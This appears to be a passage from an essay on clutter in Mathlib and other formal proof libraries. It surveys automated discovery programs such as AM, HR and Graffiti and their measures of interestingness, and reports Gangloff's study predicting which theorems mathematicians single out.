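One way to look for clutter is to count the definitions and theorems that nothing else in the library uses. *Technical Report*, an analysis of the network structure of Mathlib, ranks groups of theorems by the share that the rest of the code never cites. The share is very high among theorems produced by `to_additive`, a command that takes a theorem about multiplication and generates the matching one about addition. From the semigroup lemma above, for example, it would produce a + b + c + d = a + (b + (c + d)). In several areas of concrete mathematics, by contrast, the library uses nearly every theorem.

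An uncited theorem may still be useful, either as the main result of its area or because a project outside Mathlib relies on it. But these mirror images are close to the kind of lemma expected to clog a library, since a program wrote them and many have no use within it. They seem to do little harm, because they follow a fixed naming rule and the command regenerates them whenever the original changes, so nobody has to review or repair them one at a time. This suggests that the number of unused lemmas matters less than whether people have to attend to each one separately.

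The analysis also finds that the typical file imports a hundred to a thousand times as many declarations as its proofs use. This is partly because a Lean file that needs one lemma imports the whole file containing it, along with everything that file depends on. The ratio therefore reflects how Mathlib divides its material into files more than how much of that material is worthless.

Duplication is harder to assess. The Mizar library, an older collection of formal mathematics, introduced mandatory review in 2006, along with a tool for detecting duplicate lemmas. Baanen and colleagues mention similar tools for Lean and for Rocq, another proof assistant, but do not report how many duplicates any of them finds. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, the blogger thequantummilkman blames AI tools in part for the growing pile of open requests, but reports finding no statistics that track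 it over time. Reviewer overload is well documented, but the claim that trivial lemmas will make Mathlib itself harder to use is a prediction, and none of these works measures the effect. Strict review may have kept most such lemmas out.

### Cheap storage and machine maintenance

Disk space is no obstacle to adding more lemmas, and libraries can grow well beyond Mathlib's present size. In 2025 Mizar's library had 3.7 million lines, and the Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection for the proof assistant Isabelle, had 4.8 million. But every change to Mathlib requires rebuilding whatever depends on it, so extra code uses computing time repeatedly.

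An unused lemma usually has little effect on other proofs, but a poor definition can slow down thousands of proofs that have nothing to do with it. Lean often has to infer, for example, that the integers form a group, and it does so by searching a hierarchy of definitions. When Anne Baanen reorganized one part of that hierarchy, the number of computer instructions needed to build Mathlib fell by 19 percent.

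Another reply is that machines will do the searching and tidying. They already do much of the searching. Mathlib's users have `exact?` and a tool that finds theorems from a description in ordinary English. A duplicate is less of a nuisance if the search also shows the general version, and a program could replace most duplicates without human help.

Tidying a formal library is hard. Between 2021 and 2023, volunteers moved Mathlib to a new version of Lean that could not read the old code. A program made a first translation, and people ported about a million lines over ten months. They left more than 5,000 notes where a faithful translation had failed, and about 1,500 of these remained in 2025. Today's AI models would probably clear them much faster, since many need only local repairs that a proof checker can confirm.

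A checker cannot confirm that a definition is convenient. In Buzzard's 2025 discussion thread about AI-written proofs, the Mathlib contributor Joseph Myers imagined an AI that writes 1,000 proofs from awkward definitions and cleans up each one until it is good Lean. A person writing those proofs would notice the same inconvenience recurring and change the definitions, but the AI might never report the problem. This fairly describes a system that works on one proof at a time, but developers could have another system look for patterns across all 1,000.

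Researchers have begun to test whether models can judge such matters. In *MathlibPR*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) collected past pull requests and asked language models and agents which were ready to merge. The models struggled to tell these from requests that compiled but that reviewers sent back or never merged. Some requests may have stalled because their contributors lost interest, which no model could tell from the code, so the test may be harsher than it looks. Models newer than those tested in May 2026 may also do better. For now, this result is evidence against letting models review the queue on their own, though a model that only caught obvious duplicates could still save reviewers time.

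The blogger thequantummilkman proposes replacing judgement with a formula that combines a proof's length, its compile time and its number of style warnings. The library would accept only changes that improve the total. Baanen and colleagues describe a risk of such measures. After Mathlib began publishing counts of certain kinds of unfinished maintenance, contributors tended to work on those and neglect problems that nobody counted.

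### A library for other machines

Lemmas that no person reads could still be useful to programs. thequantummilkman quotes a proposal by Morrison and Johan Commelin for a separate library of such lemmas, called "merely true". The library would automatically accept any contribution from an approved account if it compiled without `sorry`, and nobody would review it for duplication, generality or documentation. This would reduce the load on Mathlib's reviewers and give AI developers shared material for training and proving. The library resembles the lower of Bessis's two layers, except that people would be welcome to improve what they find there.

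Under the plan, when a new version of Lean came out, the organizers would delete every file that no longer compiled, rather than repair it, and hope that somebody's agent restored it. The blogger fears that large parts of the library would regularly vanish, and would rather keep each broken theorem with a `sorry` in place of its proof. Either way, the surviving proofs would be those that some developer was willing to pay to repair, and that is a crude measure of whether anyone wants them.

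Rothgang lists existing related libraries such as Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library that builds on Mathlib, and LeanPool, which collects significant projects from outside Mathlib. Harald Schilly's reuse of lemmas from OpenAI's proof of Falconer's conjecture suggests that such collections can be worth searching. But LeanPool allows duplicate and even conflicting definitions, which are a problem for machines too. If two projects define the same concept differently, a theorem from one does not apply in the other until a person or a program proves that the definitions agree.

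## How early discovery programs filtered out dull results

Mathlib's reviewers judge by hand which correct lemmas are worth including. Researchers began trying to automate that judgement in the 1970s, because programs that generated their own mathematics soon produced more than anyone wanted to read. Most of these programs calculated an interestingness score, a number meant to predict whether mathematicians would single out a concept or statement.

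### AM and its rules of interest

Douglas Lenat wrote AM as a doctoral student at Stanford. The program started with 115 simple concepts, such as sets and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb for inventing and rating new ones (Lenat 1976, *AM*). It kept a list of possible tasks, each with reasons and a priority, and always carried out the task with the highest priority. The results led to new tasks and changed the ratings of the concepts involved.

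After AM developed the concept of divisors, it sorted numbers by how many they have. It found no number with zero divisors and only one number, 1, with a single divisor, so it lowered the ratings of both concepts. It found many numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes, and raised that concept's rating. The numbers it found with three divisors, such as 4, 9 and 25, were all perfect squares, and AM conjectured that a number has two divisors exactly when its square has three.

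Lenat estimated that AM defined about 200 new concepts. He considered 130 of them acceptable, including about two dozen significant ones, and called the other 60 or 70 "real losers". One loser was an operation that checks whether two sets are equal and inserts the answer, true or false, into a third set. Another came from composing the operation "compose" with itself.

Lenat also tested how much the ratings mattered. When he gave all the starting concepts the same rating, AM made the same main discoveries but took about three times as long. When he also made it choose tasks at random and never discard any, it slowed by a factor of at least a hundred and accumulated dull concepts.

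The rules' ratings were occasionally better than Lenat's own judgment. AM gave a high rating to numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat thought these numbers were a distraction from the primes, but he went on to develop a small theory of them and later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them in 1915. He counted two such insights and about twenty times as many stupid detours.

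### What Lenat and Lisp contributed

Critics questioned how much of AM's success came from its rules. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in a critique titled *AM*, called its techniques "somewhat obscure" despite the impressive performance. Lenat's log of the run he reported shows that AM got faster algorithms from its user at least three times, for square roots, factorizations and divisors, though he wrote that it had received no help. In their 2000 survey, *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*, Colton, Bundy and Walsh conclude that AM relied heavily on its user. A user could raise a concept's rating by naming it, and 33 of the 43 rules for rating concepts passed on interest from elsewhere, so a whole run could develop around one hint.

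AM's most impressive step was from sets to numbers. It replaced every element of a list with the same token, so any two lists of equal length became identical. Haase (1987) points out in *Discovery Systems* that the result was only a list of tokens, and that Lenat supplied the meaning when he named the concept "Numbers". The rule behind this step could recognize only a handful of ways to group lists, and AM used it just once.

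AM's programming language also helped it generate sensible candidates often enough that it could manage with a weaker filter. AM represented concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language built around lists. A Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by comparing their first elements and then repeating the test on the rest. Without the comparison, the program tests whether the lists have the same length, which is also a useful concept. In a reply to criticism, Lenat (1982) called the construction and testing of tiny Lisp programs "a fundamental source of power in AM".

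AM's performance declined as it moved away from its starting concepts. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute its ultimate limit to its inability to discover new rules of thumb for the fields it reached. It is still unclear which of the original rules were responsible for AM's results, because Lenat decided against systematically removing them to see what changed. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure of artificial intelligence because it lacked such follow-up studies.

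### HR and six measures of interest

Simon Colton and colleagues designed HR, a program dating from 1997, to run without interruption. Its user sets weights in advance for several measures of how interesting a concept is, and HR uses their weighted sum to choose which concept to develop next. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) instead learns weights from the theorems mathematicians single out. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to search for better measures.

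HR stores each concept as a table of data about its examples and builds new tables from old ones. When two tables are identical, it conjectures that the concepts are equivalent. In group theory, for instance, HR conjectured that an element a satisfies a ∗ a = a exactly when a is the identity. A theorem prover called Otter easily proved this. When Otter fails, another program looks for a counterexample. If it finds one, HR adds it to its data and recalculates its scores.

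Colton and colleagues compared HR with AM and three other programs, and identified six measures of interest.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Plausibility | Whether a conjecture agrees with all the stored examples |
| Novelty | Whether a concept or conjecture differs from earlier ones and is not an obvious consequence of them |
| Surprise | How little the two sides of a conjecture have in common. HR calculates the proportion of earlier concepts that went into only one of the two |
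| Applicability | The proportion of stored examples that satisfy a concept, or the conditions of a conjecture |
| Complexity | How much goes into a definition. HR counts the earlier concepts used to build it |
| Utility | How well a concept or conjecture performs a task that the user has set |

If two equivalent definitions draw on ten earlier concepts between them and share two, for example, their surprise score is 0.8.

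Novelty checks address needless special cases, a problem also familiar from Mathlib. Before keeping the conjecture that P and R together imply Q, HR tries to prove that P alone implies Q, and then that R alone does. If either proof succeeds, HR keeps the stronger result and discards the original. A geometry program by Rajiv Bagai and colleagues produced fewer needless special cases by constructing the most general diagrams first.

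A concept's applicability, or how many examples it has, can count for or against it. The only even prime is 2, so one program might discard "even prime" for having too few examples, while another might report that there is only one. Lenat listed even primes among AM's obviously trivial concepts.

Colton and colleagues acknowledge that a program usually has to score a result as soon as it appears, even though how interesting the result is may not become clear until much later. They suggest that Fermat's Last Theorem could easily have ended up in the appendix of a number theory textbook if it had been easier to prove.

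HR found 14 interesting sequences of whole numbers missing from the standard encyclopedia of such sequences. Mathematicians had already defined one of them in 1990, but Colton and colleagues believed the others were new. HR also found theorems about these sequences, including that if a number's divisors add up to a prime, it has a prime number of divisors. For example, 16 has five divisors, which add up to 31. An encyclopedia can include curiosities, so these finds are weaker evidence of significance than use in later mathematics would be.

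### Sutcliffe's filters for proved theorems

Larry Wos, a pioneer of automated reasoning, asked what properties would let a program find new and interesting theorems instead of proving ones that people had conjectured. Quaresma, Graziani and Nicoletti (2023) split this into two problems, discovering theorems and selecting the interesting ones. Geoff Sutcliffe and colleagues used an existing prover for the first and concentrated on the second. Their system, AGInT, is closer to today's situation than AM because it filters statements that a machine has already proved.

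*Automated Generation of Interesting Theorems* explains that any set of axioms has many boring consequences, with a few interesting ones scattered among them. AGInT has a prover called E derive consequences, and then applies the following measures, according to TPTP's *AGInT*, from the website of Sutcliffe's collection of test problems:

- obviousness, the size of the derivation;
- weight, the number of symbols in the statement;
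- complexity, the number of different symbols;
- surprise, whether symbols occur together that usually do not;
- intensity, how much information from the axioms the theorem condenses;
- adaptivity, how tightly the theorem constrains its variables;
- focus, the balance between positive and negated parts of the statement;
- usefulness, the proportion of the theorem's own consequences that are interesting.

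The program adjusts its thresholds as it runs. It then removes redundant theorems, including any that a more general theorem covers, and uses the remaining theorems as starting points for another round.

Usefulness is the fraction of a theorem's consequences that count as interesting. The measure is partly circular, because the other filters help decide which consequences count. A theorem with ten consequences scores 0.4 when four of them pass, even if a mathematician would want none of the four.

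The system reportedly identified interesting theorems that experts had not singled out. That would be the most valuable thing a filter could do, but someone has to read such theorems to check that they are interesting. The tests listed in TPTP's *Automated Generation of Interesting Theorems* were logic puzzles and elementary set theory, where this is fairly easy. TPTP's *Automatic Theorem Discovery* includes an "imprecise understanding of interestingness" among the remaining problems.

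### Graffiti and the Dalmatian rule

Siemion Fajtlowicz's 1980s program Graffiti avoids most of this difficulty by conjecturing only inequalities between numbers that describe a graph, such as its number of vertices (points). Many of these numbers take a long time to compute, so good bounds on them are useful to mathematicians.

A true inequality also has endless weaker versions, since a quantity that is at most 10 is also at most 11, 12 and so on. Fajtlowicz addressed this with the Dalmatian rule, which keeps a conjectured bound only if, on at least one stored graph, it is sharper than every bound already kept. *The Optimist* (2024) describes this as a significance test, used alongside a truth test that requires the bound to hold for every stored graph.

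Consider upper bounds for the independence number α, the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Let n be the number of vertices, δ the smallest number of neighbours that any vertex has, and μ the largest number of edges one can choose without two of them meeting. Three bounds are easy to prove for any graph that has an edge:

- α ≤ n − 1, because the set must leave out at least one end of an edge.
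- α ≤ n − δ, because a vertex in the set has at least δ neighbours, and all of them must stay out.
- α ≤ n − μ, because the set must leave out at least one end of each of the μ chosen edges.

Suppose the program stores two graphs and tests the bounds in this order, followed by n − μ + 1. One graph is K4, which has four vertices and an edge between every pair, so δ = 3 and μ = 2. The other is a path, with four vertices joined in a row, so δ = 1 and μ = 2.

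| | K4 | Path | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| n − 1 | 3 | 3 | Kept as the first bound |
| n − δ | 1 | 3 | Kept, because 1 is less than 3 on K4 |
| n − μ | 2 | 2 | Kept, because 2 is less than 3 on the path |
| n − μ + 1 | 3 | 3 | Rejected, because it is not the sharpest on either graph |
| True value of α | 1 | 2 | |

The rejected bound is true but adds nothing to the others. The bound n − 1 is now unnecessary too, since n − δ is at least as sharp on both graphs. Fajtlowicz removed such conjectures by hand and stored them separately so he could restore them if somebody disproved the stronger one.

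Together with this pruning, the rule can limit how much people have to read. If a program keeps a bound only while that bound alone is the sharpest on some stored graph, it can never keep more bounds than it has stored graphs. The scores in AM and HR rank results but do not limit their number in this way.

Graffiti also has a beagle rule, which rejects inequalities whose two sides are too similar in meaning, and an echo rule, which rejects a conjecture about a special type of graph if it also seems to hold for a broader type. *Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI* (2023) gives a stricter version of the Dalmatian rule, which requires a new bound to equal the true value on some object where no earlier bound did. In the example, n − δ passes because it is exact on K4, and n − μ passes because it is exact on the path, but n − 1 fails because it is exact on neither.

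### Papers from Graffiti's conjectures

Colton and colleagues report that more than 60 papers had investigated Graffiti's conjectures by 2000. They do not report how many conjectures the program had kept, so their survey does not show what proportion led to a paper. One of the conjectures was that α is at least as large as a number called the residue. *In Reverie Together* (2025) credits Odile Favaron and colleagues with proving it, and *Automated conjecturing with TxGraffiti* (2024) cites a 1991 paper on the residue by Favaron and two co-authors.

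The calculation of the residue starts with a list of how many neighbours each vertex has. Each step removes the largest number, d, and subtracts 1 from each of the next d largest. When only zeros remain, the residue is the number of zeros. For K4, the list goes from 3, 3, 3, 3 to 2, 2, 2, then 1, 1, then 0. For the path, 2, 2, 1, 1 becomes 1, 1, 0 and then 0, 0. The residues are 1 and 2, the same as the independence numbers.

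Other conjectures took much longer to prove. In *Energy and independence number*, Kumar and Pragada (2026) proved one from the 1980s, that a graph's energy is at least 2(n − α). The energy is the sum of the absolute values of the eigenvalues of the matrix that records the graph's edges. The eigenvalues of K4 are 3, −1, −1 and −1, so its energy is 6, which equals the bound. The path has an energy of about 4.47, which is above its bound of 4.

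*Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees* (2026) proves three conjectures from Graffiti.pc, Ermelinda DeLaViña's successor to Graffiti. One dates from 2005 and was also in Formal Conjectures, the library from which AlphaProof Nexus took its Erdős problems. As with those problems, the conjecture's age alone does not show that it was hard.

Randy Davila has maintained a newer successor, TxGraffiti, since 2017. *Conjectures of TxGraffiti* (Caro, Davila and colleagues, 2021) proves and generalizes several of the program's conjectures about the independence number and related quantities. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning generated conjectures with TxGraffiti* (Davila, 2024) reports that many of the program's surprising conjectures have led to journal publications. *In Reverie Together* lists some that are still open, including one that combines the residue with another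 bound on the independence number and that attracted attention from colleagues. TxGraffiti's conjectures have evidently found some readers, but Davila wrote the program and co-authored the 2021 paper, so that paper is weaker evidence of outside interest than one by mathematicians unconnected to the program.

### Sharper but not more important

The bounds kept by the Dalmatian rule depend on which graphs the program has stored. In the example, the kept bounds already give the true value of α on both graphs, so the rule would reject any further true bound, however deep. Adding a pentagon would allow the program to accept new bounds, because n − δ and n − μ both give 3 for the pentagon, while its α is 2.

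The program would also keep a false conjecture, that α is at most half the number of vertices, rounded down. This bound holds on all three graphs and gives 2 on the pentagon, which is sharper than the other bounds, so the program would accept it. A star with one centre and three outer vertices refutes the conjecture, because the outer vertices form an independent set of three and half of four is only two. Graffiti would then add the star to its database, which consists of graphs that have refuted earlier conjectures.

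The rule ensures that a new bound improves on the stored ones in at least one case. *Advancements in Research Mathematics through AI* claims that it ensures every new conjecture contributes "something unique and substantial", but the improvement need not be substantial. The bounds n − δ and n − μ both pass, although each has a one-sentence proof. In practice, Fajtlowicz did much of the judging of significance himself. He chose the quantities that Graffiti compared, left out conjectures he could easily prove, and sent promising ones to graph theorists who might be interested.

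The rule also works only on results that can be compared on a single scale, so, like the map of equational laws, it would not help with a collection of unrelated theorems. Even when results are comparable, it can discard the more important one. Given OpenAI's zero-free bound for the zeta function and Liu's tiny improvement on it, the Dalmatian rule would keep Liu's bound and, with pruning, remove OpenAI's, although OpenAI's was the breakthrough.

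## Predicting which theorems mathematicians will single out

The designers of AM, HR and Graffiti chose their measures of interest by judgement. Newer programs still mostly use one measure each, and each of those measures has counterexamples. Gangloff notes that nobody had compared these measures with what mathematicians actually single out. His November 2026 preprint makes that comparison for theorems, using the choices mathematicians have made in formal libraries and papers.

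### Long proofs of short statements

The simplest current measure divides the length of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement. Gangloff credits it to Patel, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover Interesting Mathematics*. A high ratio suggests that a theorem is easy to state but hard to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem has a very high ratio, since its statement fits on one line and Anthropic's formal proof is 13 million lines long.

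Gangloff points out that the ratio can also be high for a routine computation and low for a classic theorem, such as Euclid's that there are infinitely many primes, which he proved in a few lines. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme counterexample, the statement that a given formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Pavel Pudlák showed that any proof of this statement inside the system must be at least a fixed multiple of √k symbols long. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, the statement is still short because k is easy to write down, but the proof needs something like 10⁵⁰ symbols. Choosing k = 10²⁰⁰ gives a far higher ratio, and a program could keep increasing k forever without producing anything more interesting than the first statement.

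### Compression

Other measures are based on how much definitions and earlier theorems shorten mathematics. Decimal notation, for example, replaces a thousand strokes with four digits. Aksenov and colleagues measured this shortening in Mathlib by comparing the number of tokens (words and symbols) in each item as written with its length after every name is replaced by what it stands for, until only Lean's basic vocabulary remains. The typical written length stays at around 50 to 120 tokens however many layers of definitions lie underneath, but the expanded length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest item expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

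They argue that human mathematics is the small part of all provable mathematics that can be shortened in this way. For contrast, they consider theorems that a given logical formula is false under every assignment of true and false to its variables. For typical formulas, computer scientists believe that even the shortest proofs are exponentially long and amount to checking every assignment, so no clever definition would make them short. A program looking for interesting theorems should therefore search where the expanded length is many times the written length.

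Mathlib contains a good counterexample to using that ratio as a score. The theorem `infinitesimal_zero` says that zero is infinitesimal in the hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities. It has 8 tokens and expands to 3.6 × 10³¹ symbols, a ratio of 4.5 × 10³⁰. The theorem is trivial, and its ratio is enormous only because the definition of the hyperreals depends on so much else. Aksenov and colleagues acknowledge that Mathlib has many such special cases, and that the measure could push a program towards abstraction for its own sake.

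They propose combining this ratio with the proof-to-statement ratio in a version of PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. Imagine someone wandering through the library. From item u, they move to item v with probability

α · w(u,v)/W(u) + (1 − α) · J(v)/Z,

where w(u,v) is the number of times u refers to v, W(u) is the total number of references in u, J(v) combines v's two ratios, and Z is the sum of J over the whole library. With probability α, then, they follow a reference, and otherwise they jump to a random item, most often one with high ratios. An item's score is the share of time they spend there. This gives credit to results that support other highly compressed results, but a dull lemma that everything cites could also rank high. Aksenov and colleagues have not yet compared any of their scores with human judgements.

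Yoshua Bengio and Nikolay Malkin (2024) look for short statements that bring many provable statements within reach. Gangloff turns this into a formula for how much a library saves by stating a theorem once instead of repeating its proof inside every proof that uses it. If n proofs use the theorem, the saving is n − 1 times the length of its proof, minus the length of its statement. Suppose a lemma for rearranging brackets has a 5-token proof and a 10-token statement, and 10,000 proofs use it. It saves 9,999 × 5 − 10 = 49,985 tokens. A deep theorem with a 20,000-token proof and a 30-token statement, used in two proofs, saves 20,000 − 30 = 19,970. The formula therefore ranks the bracket lemma above the deep theorem, although mathematicians would not find the lemma more interesting.

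Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, include a similar measure in their criteria for a program that discovers mathematics. The program should select a small number of its results as discoveries and give reasons, such as how far each one shortens other proofs. As an example of what to leave out, they join every pair of known statements with "and", and repeat this with the results. Ten statements become roughly 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. None of these joined statements would shorten other proofs by much. Fermat's Last Theorem wouldn't either, because hardly any other proof relies on it. Barkeshli and colleagues also want independent checks on the program's choices, including human evaluation.

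### Searching for a measure, or asking a model

Tsoukalas and colleagues searched for the measure automatically. A language model wrote short Python programs that score mathematical concepts, and a search procedure repeatedly kept the best programs and had the model vary them. To test a program, the team used its scores to guide a discovery system modelled on HR in 60-second runs. They counted how many of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook the system rediscovered.

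Starting from basic arithmetic, the best programs led to about 24 of the 180 items per run. Random choices led to 4.4 and an equal mix of HR's measures to 5.9. The best single measure, which favours concepts built in few steps, led to 8.6. But one of the best programs gave the concept "equals" far too high a score, which filled the theory with redundant or vacuous statements. The test also gives a program no credit for leading to an important concept that isn't in the textbook.

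Many developers ask a language model what is interesting. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), a model is prompted to grade a conjecture's interest from 1 to 3, where 1 means that few would care. The model also gives separate grades for ambition and for whether a proof would need new ideas, and it can search the literature first. Gangloff lists *MECA* (2026) among the systems that use critic agents to assess the research value of conjectures. Such judges may recognize famous results instead of judging them, a worry that also applies to Proof Atlas's AI-ranked list of open problems.

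### Three records of mathematicians' choices

Gangloff compares scores with three records of which theorems people have singled out in Mathlib. He analyses 237,115 theorems written by hand, leaving out declarations that Lean generates.

| Label | Who chose the theorem | How they singled it out | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | Authors of a Mathlib file | Put it under "Main results" in the file's documentation | 3,205 |
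| Listed | Curators | Linked it from a list of famous theorems, an undergraduate syllabus or an overview of Mathlib | 414 |
| Named | The wider community | Gave it a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" | 1,684 |

The labels overlap very little. For any two of them, at most a tenth of the theorems that have either label have both.

He describes each theorem by 15 features that a program can compute once the theorem is proved. Some concern the statement, such as its length, the number of hypotheses, how low a probability a language model assigns to the text, and how much it differs from earlier results. Others concern the proof, including its length relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results the proof depends on, and how evenly the results it uses are spread across subfields. He converts each feature to a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so that theorems gain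 no advantage from being in an area where all proofs are long.

The score is a weighted sum of these percentiles:

score(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w₁₅φ₁₅(x),

where φ₁(x) is theorem x's percentile on the first feature and w₁ is the weight of that feature. Gangloff fits the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and tests them on files he did not use for fitting.

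He reports accuracy as AUROC, the chance that a theorem people singled out scores higher than one they did not. Suppose the two chosen theorems in a subfield score 9 and 4, and the three others score 7, 3 and 1. The chosen theorem scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Basis of the score | Marked | Listed | Named |
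|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-to-statement ratio | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use in Mathlib | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The 15 features together beat each individual measure by a clear margin. Later use is the weakest of these measures, and adding it to the 15 features changes the AUROC by at most 0.003. Readers can therefore triage theorems without waiting years to see which ones others use.

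The judge is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 2024 language model, which rated each statement from 0 (a routine technical lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark). Gangloff hid the theorems' names from it. On a subset of about 24,000 theorems he also showed it the proofs, which raised its AUROC to 0.761, 0.820 and 0.794. The features scored 0.748, 0.775 and 0.812 on the same theorems, so the judge and the features did about equally well except on the curated lists, where the judge was better. Combining them gave 0.790, 0.834 and 0.835. A larger judge, also from 2024, gave similar results. Much stronger models exist now, so these figures probably underestimate what a judge can do.

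Gangloff also finds that the three groups value much the same things. If he ranks marked theorems with one set of weights shared by all three groups, the AUROC falls only from 0.783 to 0.758. The shared weights keep 91 percent of the advantage over chance for this label and 98 or 99 percent for the other two. A theorem tends to score well if its proof is long for its statement, rests on a deep chain of results from several subfields and differs from earlier results. Giving each subfield its own weights doesn't improve predictions, so algebraists and probabilists apparently don't need separate filters. Individual authors have stable preferences of their own, but these are small compared with the preferences they share.

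### Other libraries, papers and later citations

One community built Mathlib, so Gangloff tried Mathlib's shared weights on two other formal libraries, Metamath and HOL Light. Only five features exist in all three libraries. The table compares Mathlib's weights with weights fitted to each library, using those five features.

| Theorems to pick out | Mathlib's weights | The library's own weights |
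|---|---|---|
| Metamath, a list of 100 famous theorems | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Metamath, named after a person | 0.672 | 0.654 |
| Metamath, other names | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| HOL Light, the same list of 100 | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| HOL Light, named after a person | 0.749 | 0.715 |
| HOL Light, other names | 0.536 | 0.741 |

The weights transfer well to theorems named after people and to Metamath's list of famous results. The HOL Light list is harder to interpret because only 27 of its theorems are in the part of the library studied. The weights fail on results with other kinds of names. In Metamath, most of these are elementary laws, such as the commutative law, and Mathlib's weights rank them lower than chance would.

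Prediction is harder for ordinary papers than for Mathlib. Gangloff took 20,144 papers from 2010 to 2018 on the preprint server arXiv and tried to predict which results their authors state in the introduction. Features of the statement give an AUROC of only 0.529, features of the proof 0.626, and the judge 0.669. These figures are low partly because he compares each result with others from the same paper, which its authors already thought worth stating. Informal proofs also leave most of their dependencies implicit, so the chains of earlier results that help so much in Mathlib are largely missing. The arXiv figures are a better guide than the Mathlib ones to how well such a score would work on the roughly 420 OpenAI manuscripts that have no Lean proof.

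The judge might have memorized which results mattered if the papers were in its training data. To check, Gangloff repeated the test on 1,418 papers posted after the release of the language models he used. The judge scored slightly higher on these than on older papers (0.702 against 0.674), and so did the features. He attributes the improvement to the recent papers' more complete source files. Memorization of particular papers therefore doesn't explain the judge's success.

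He also tried to predict which results later papers would cite by number, as in "Theorem 3.2 of [12]". Within a paper, the features score 0.569, the judge 0.591 and both together 0.601. Checking whether the authors stated a result in the introduction, and whether they called it a theorem, a proposition or a lemma, does better, scoring 0.625. Adding the features and judge to the authors' choices raises this by 0.025. A human author's opinion of a result is thus better evidence than either automatic score, but many machine-written papers have no author with such an opinion.

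These citation figures may be somewhat low, because Gangloff had to reconstruct how each paper numbered its results and sometimes matched a citation to the wrong result.

### Close variants, definitions and the canon

The most serious failure for triage is in ranking versions of the same theorem. Gangloff had a language model write special cases, weaker versions, generalizations and trivial variants of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, and kept the variants that another model could prove. He then checked how often a score ranked the original above all its variants.

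Most of the features' apparent success came from measuring how expected each statement was, given the text before it in the file. People had written that text to lead up to the original theorem, so it revealed which statement was the original. Without this information, the features put the original first in 33 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the judge and 21 percent by chance.

Even the 33 percent may overstate how well the weights work. Gangloff also fitted weights with one type of variant left out, then tested them on that type. The original scored higher than a weaker version or a generalization only slightly more than half the time, and higher than a special case only 16 percent of the time. He concludes that the weights reflected how the language model builds its variants rather than what makes the original better.

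A program that generates lemmas often produces such families, like the versions of one associativity rule for numbers, groups and semigroups. This kind of score might help identify a family worth examining, but people or another tool would still have to choose the right version. HR's check for unnecessary special cases would help, though it wouldn't show whether the most general version is also the most useful.

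Definitions are also hard to rank early. Of Mathlib's 43,306 definitions, its authors mark 2,735 as main ones. Features available when a definition is written predict which ones are marked with an AUROC of 0.609, and the judge reaches only 0.549. Later use is a better predictor, at 0.677, but Gangloff found that a definition's form in the July 2024 version of Mathlib was almost no help in predicting how much people would use it later. This seems to be because people value a definition for the theorems it makes possible, which don't exist yet. A filter for theorems would miss good concepts, which Bessis and others consider the most valuable thing mathematicians produce.

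The judge, on the other hand, outperforms the features on the established canon, the results that people teach, survey and list as landmarks. Gangloff tested this by training on Mathlib's curated lists from four past dates and predicting later additions. The judge reached AUROCs of 0.845 to 0.891, against 0.802 to 0.853 for the features. Most of the additions were classical theorems that mathematicians had valued for decades before someone added them to Mathlib, so the test measured knowledge of the canon more than foresight. The judge's advantage would presumably disappear on new results, which aren't in any canon.

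The features can't capture a theorem's history either. Mathematicians value a solution partly because the problem stayed open for a long time, but the statement and proof don't record that. Gangloff suggests adding this information from lists of open problems, such as Bloom's Erdős site. But problems that stayed open because nobody tried them would then get undeserved credit.

### What this accuracy saves a reader

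The practical value of an AUROC above 0.8 depends on how rare good results are. Suppose a machine produces 100,000 certified lemmas, of which 1,000 deserve reading, and a reader wants to find half of those. If she read in random order, she would have to read about 50,000 lemmas.

Suppose a program ranks the lemmas with an AUROC of 0.81, close to the average of Gangloff's three figures for the features, and that the scores of the good and dull lemmas follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation. The two means must then be 1.24 standard deviations apart. Half of the good lemmas score above the mean for good lemmas, but so do 10.7 percent of the 99,000 dull ones, or about 10,600. The reader therefore has to go through about 11,100 lemmas to find 500 good ones, so only 4.5 percent of the lemmas they read are good.

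| AUROC | Lemmas read to find 500 good ones | Share worth reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random order) | 50,000 | 1% |
| 0.60 | 36,100 | 1.4% |
| 0.81 | 11,100 | 4.5% |
| 0.87 | 6,000 | 8.3% |

These figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements. In them, an accuracy like Gangloff's 0.60 for citations saves little reading, while 0.81 saves more than three-quarters of it. But even at 0.81, someone spending five minutes on each lemma would need about 925 hours.

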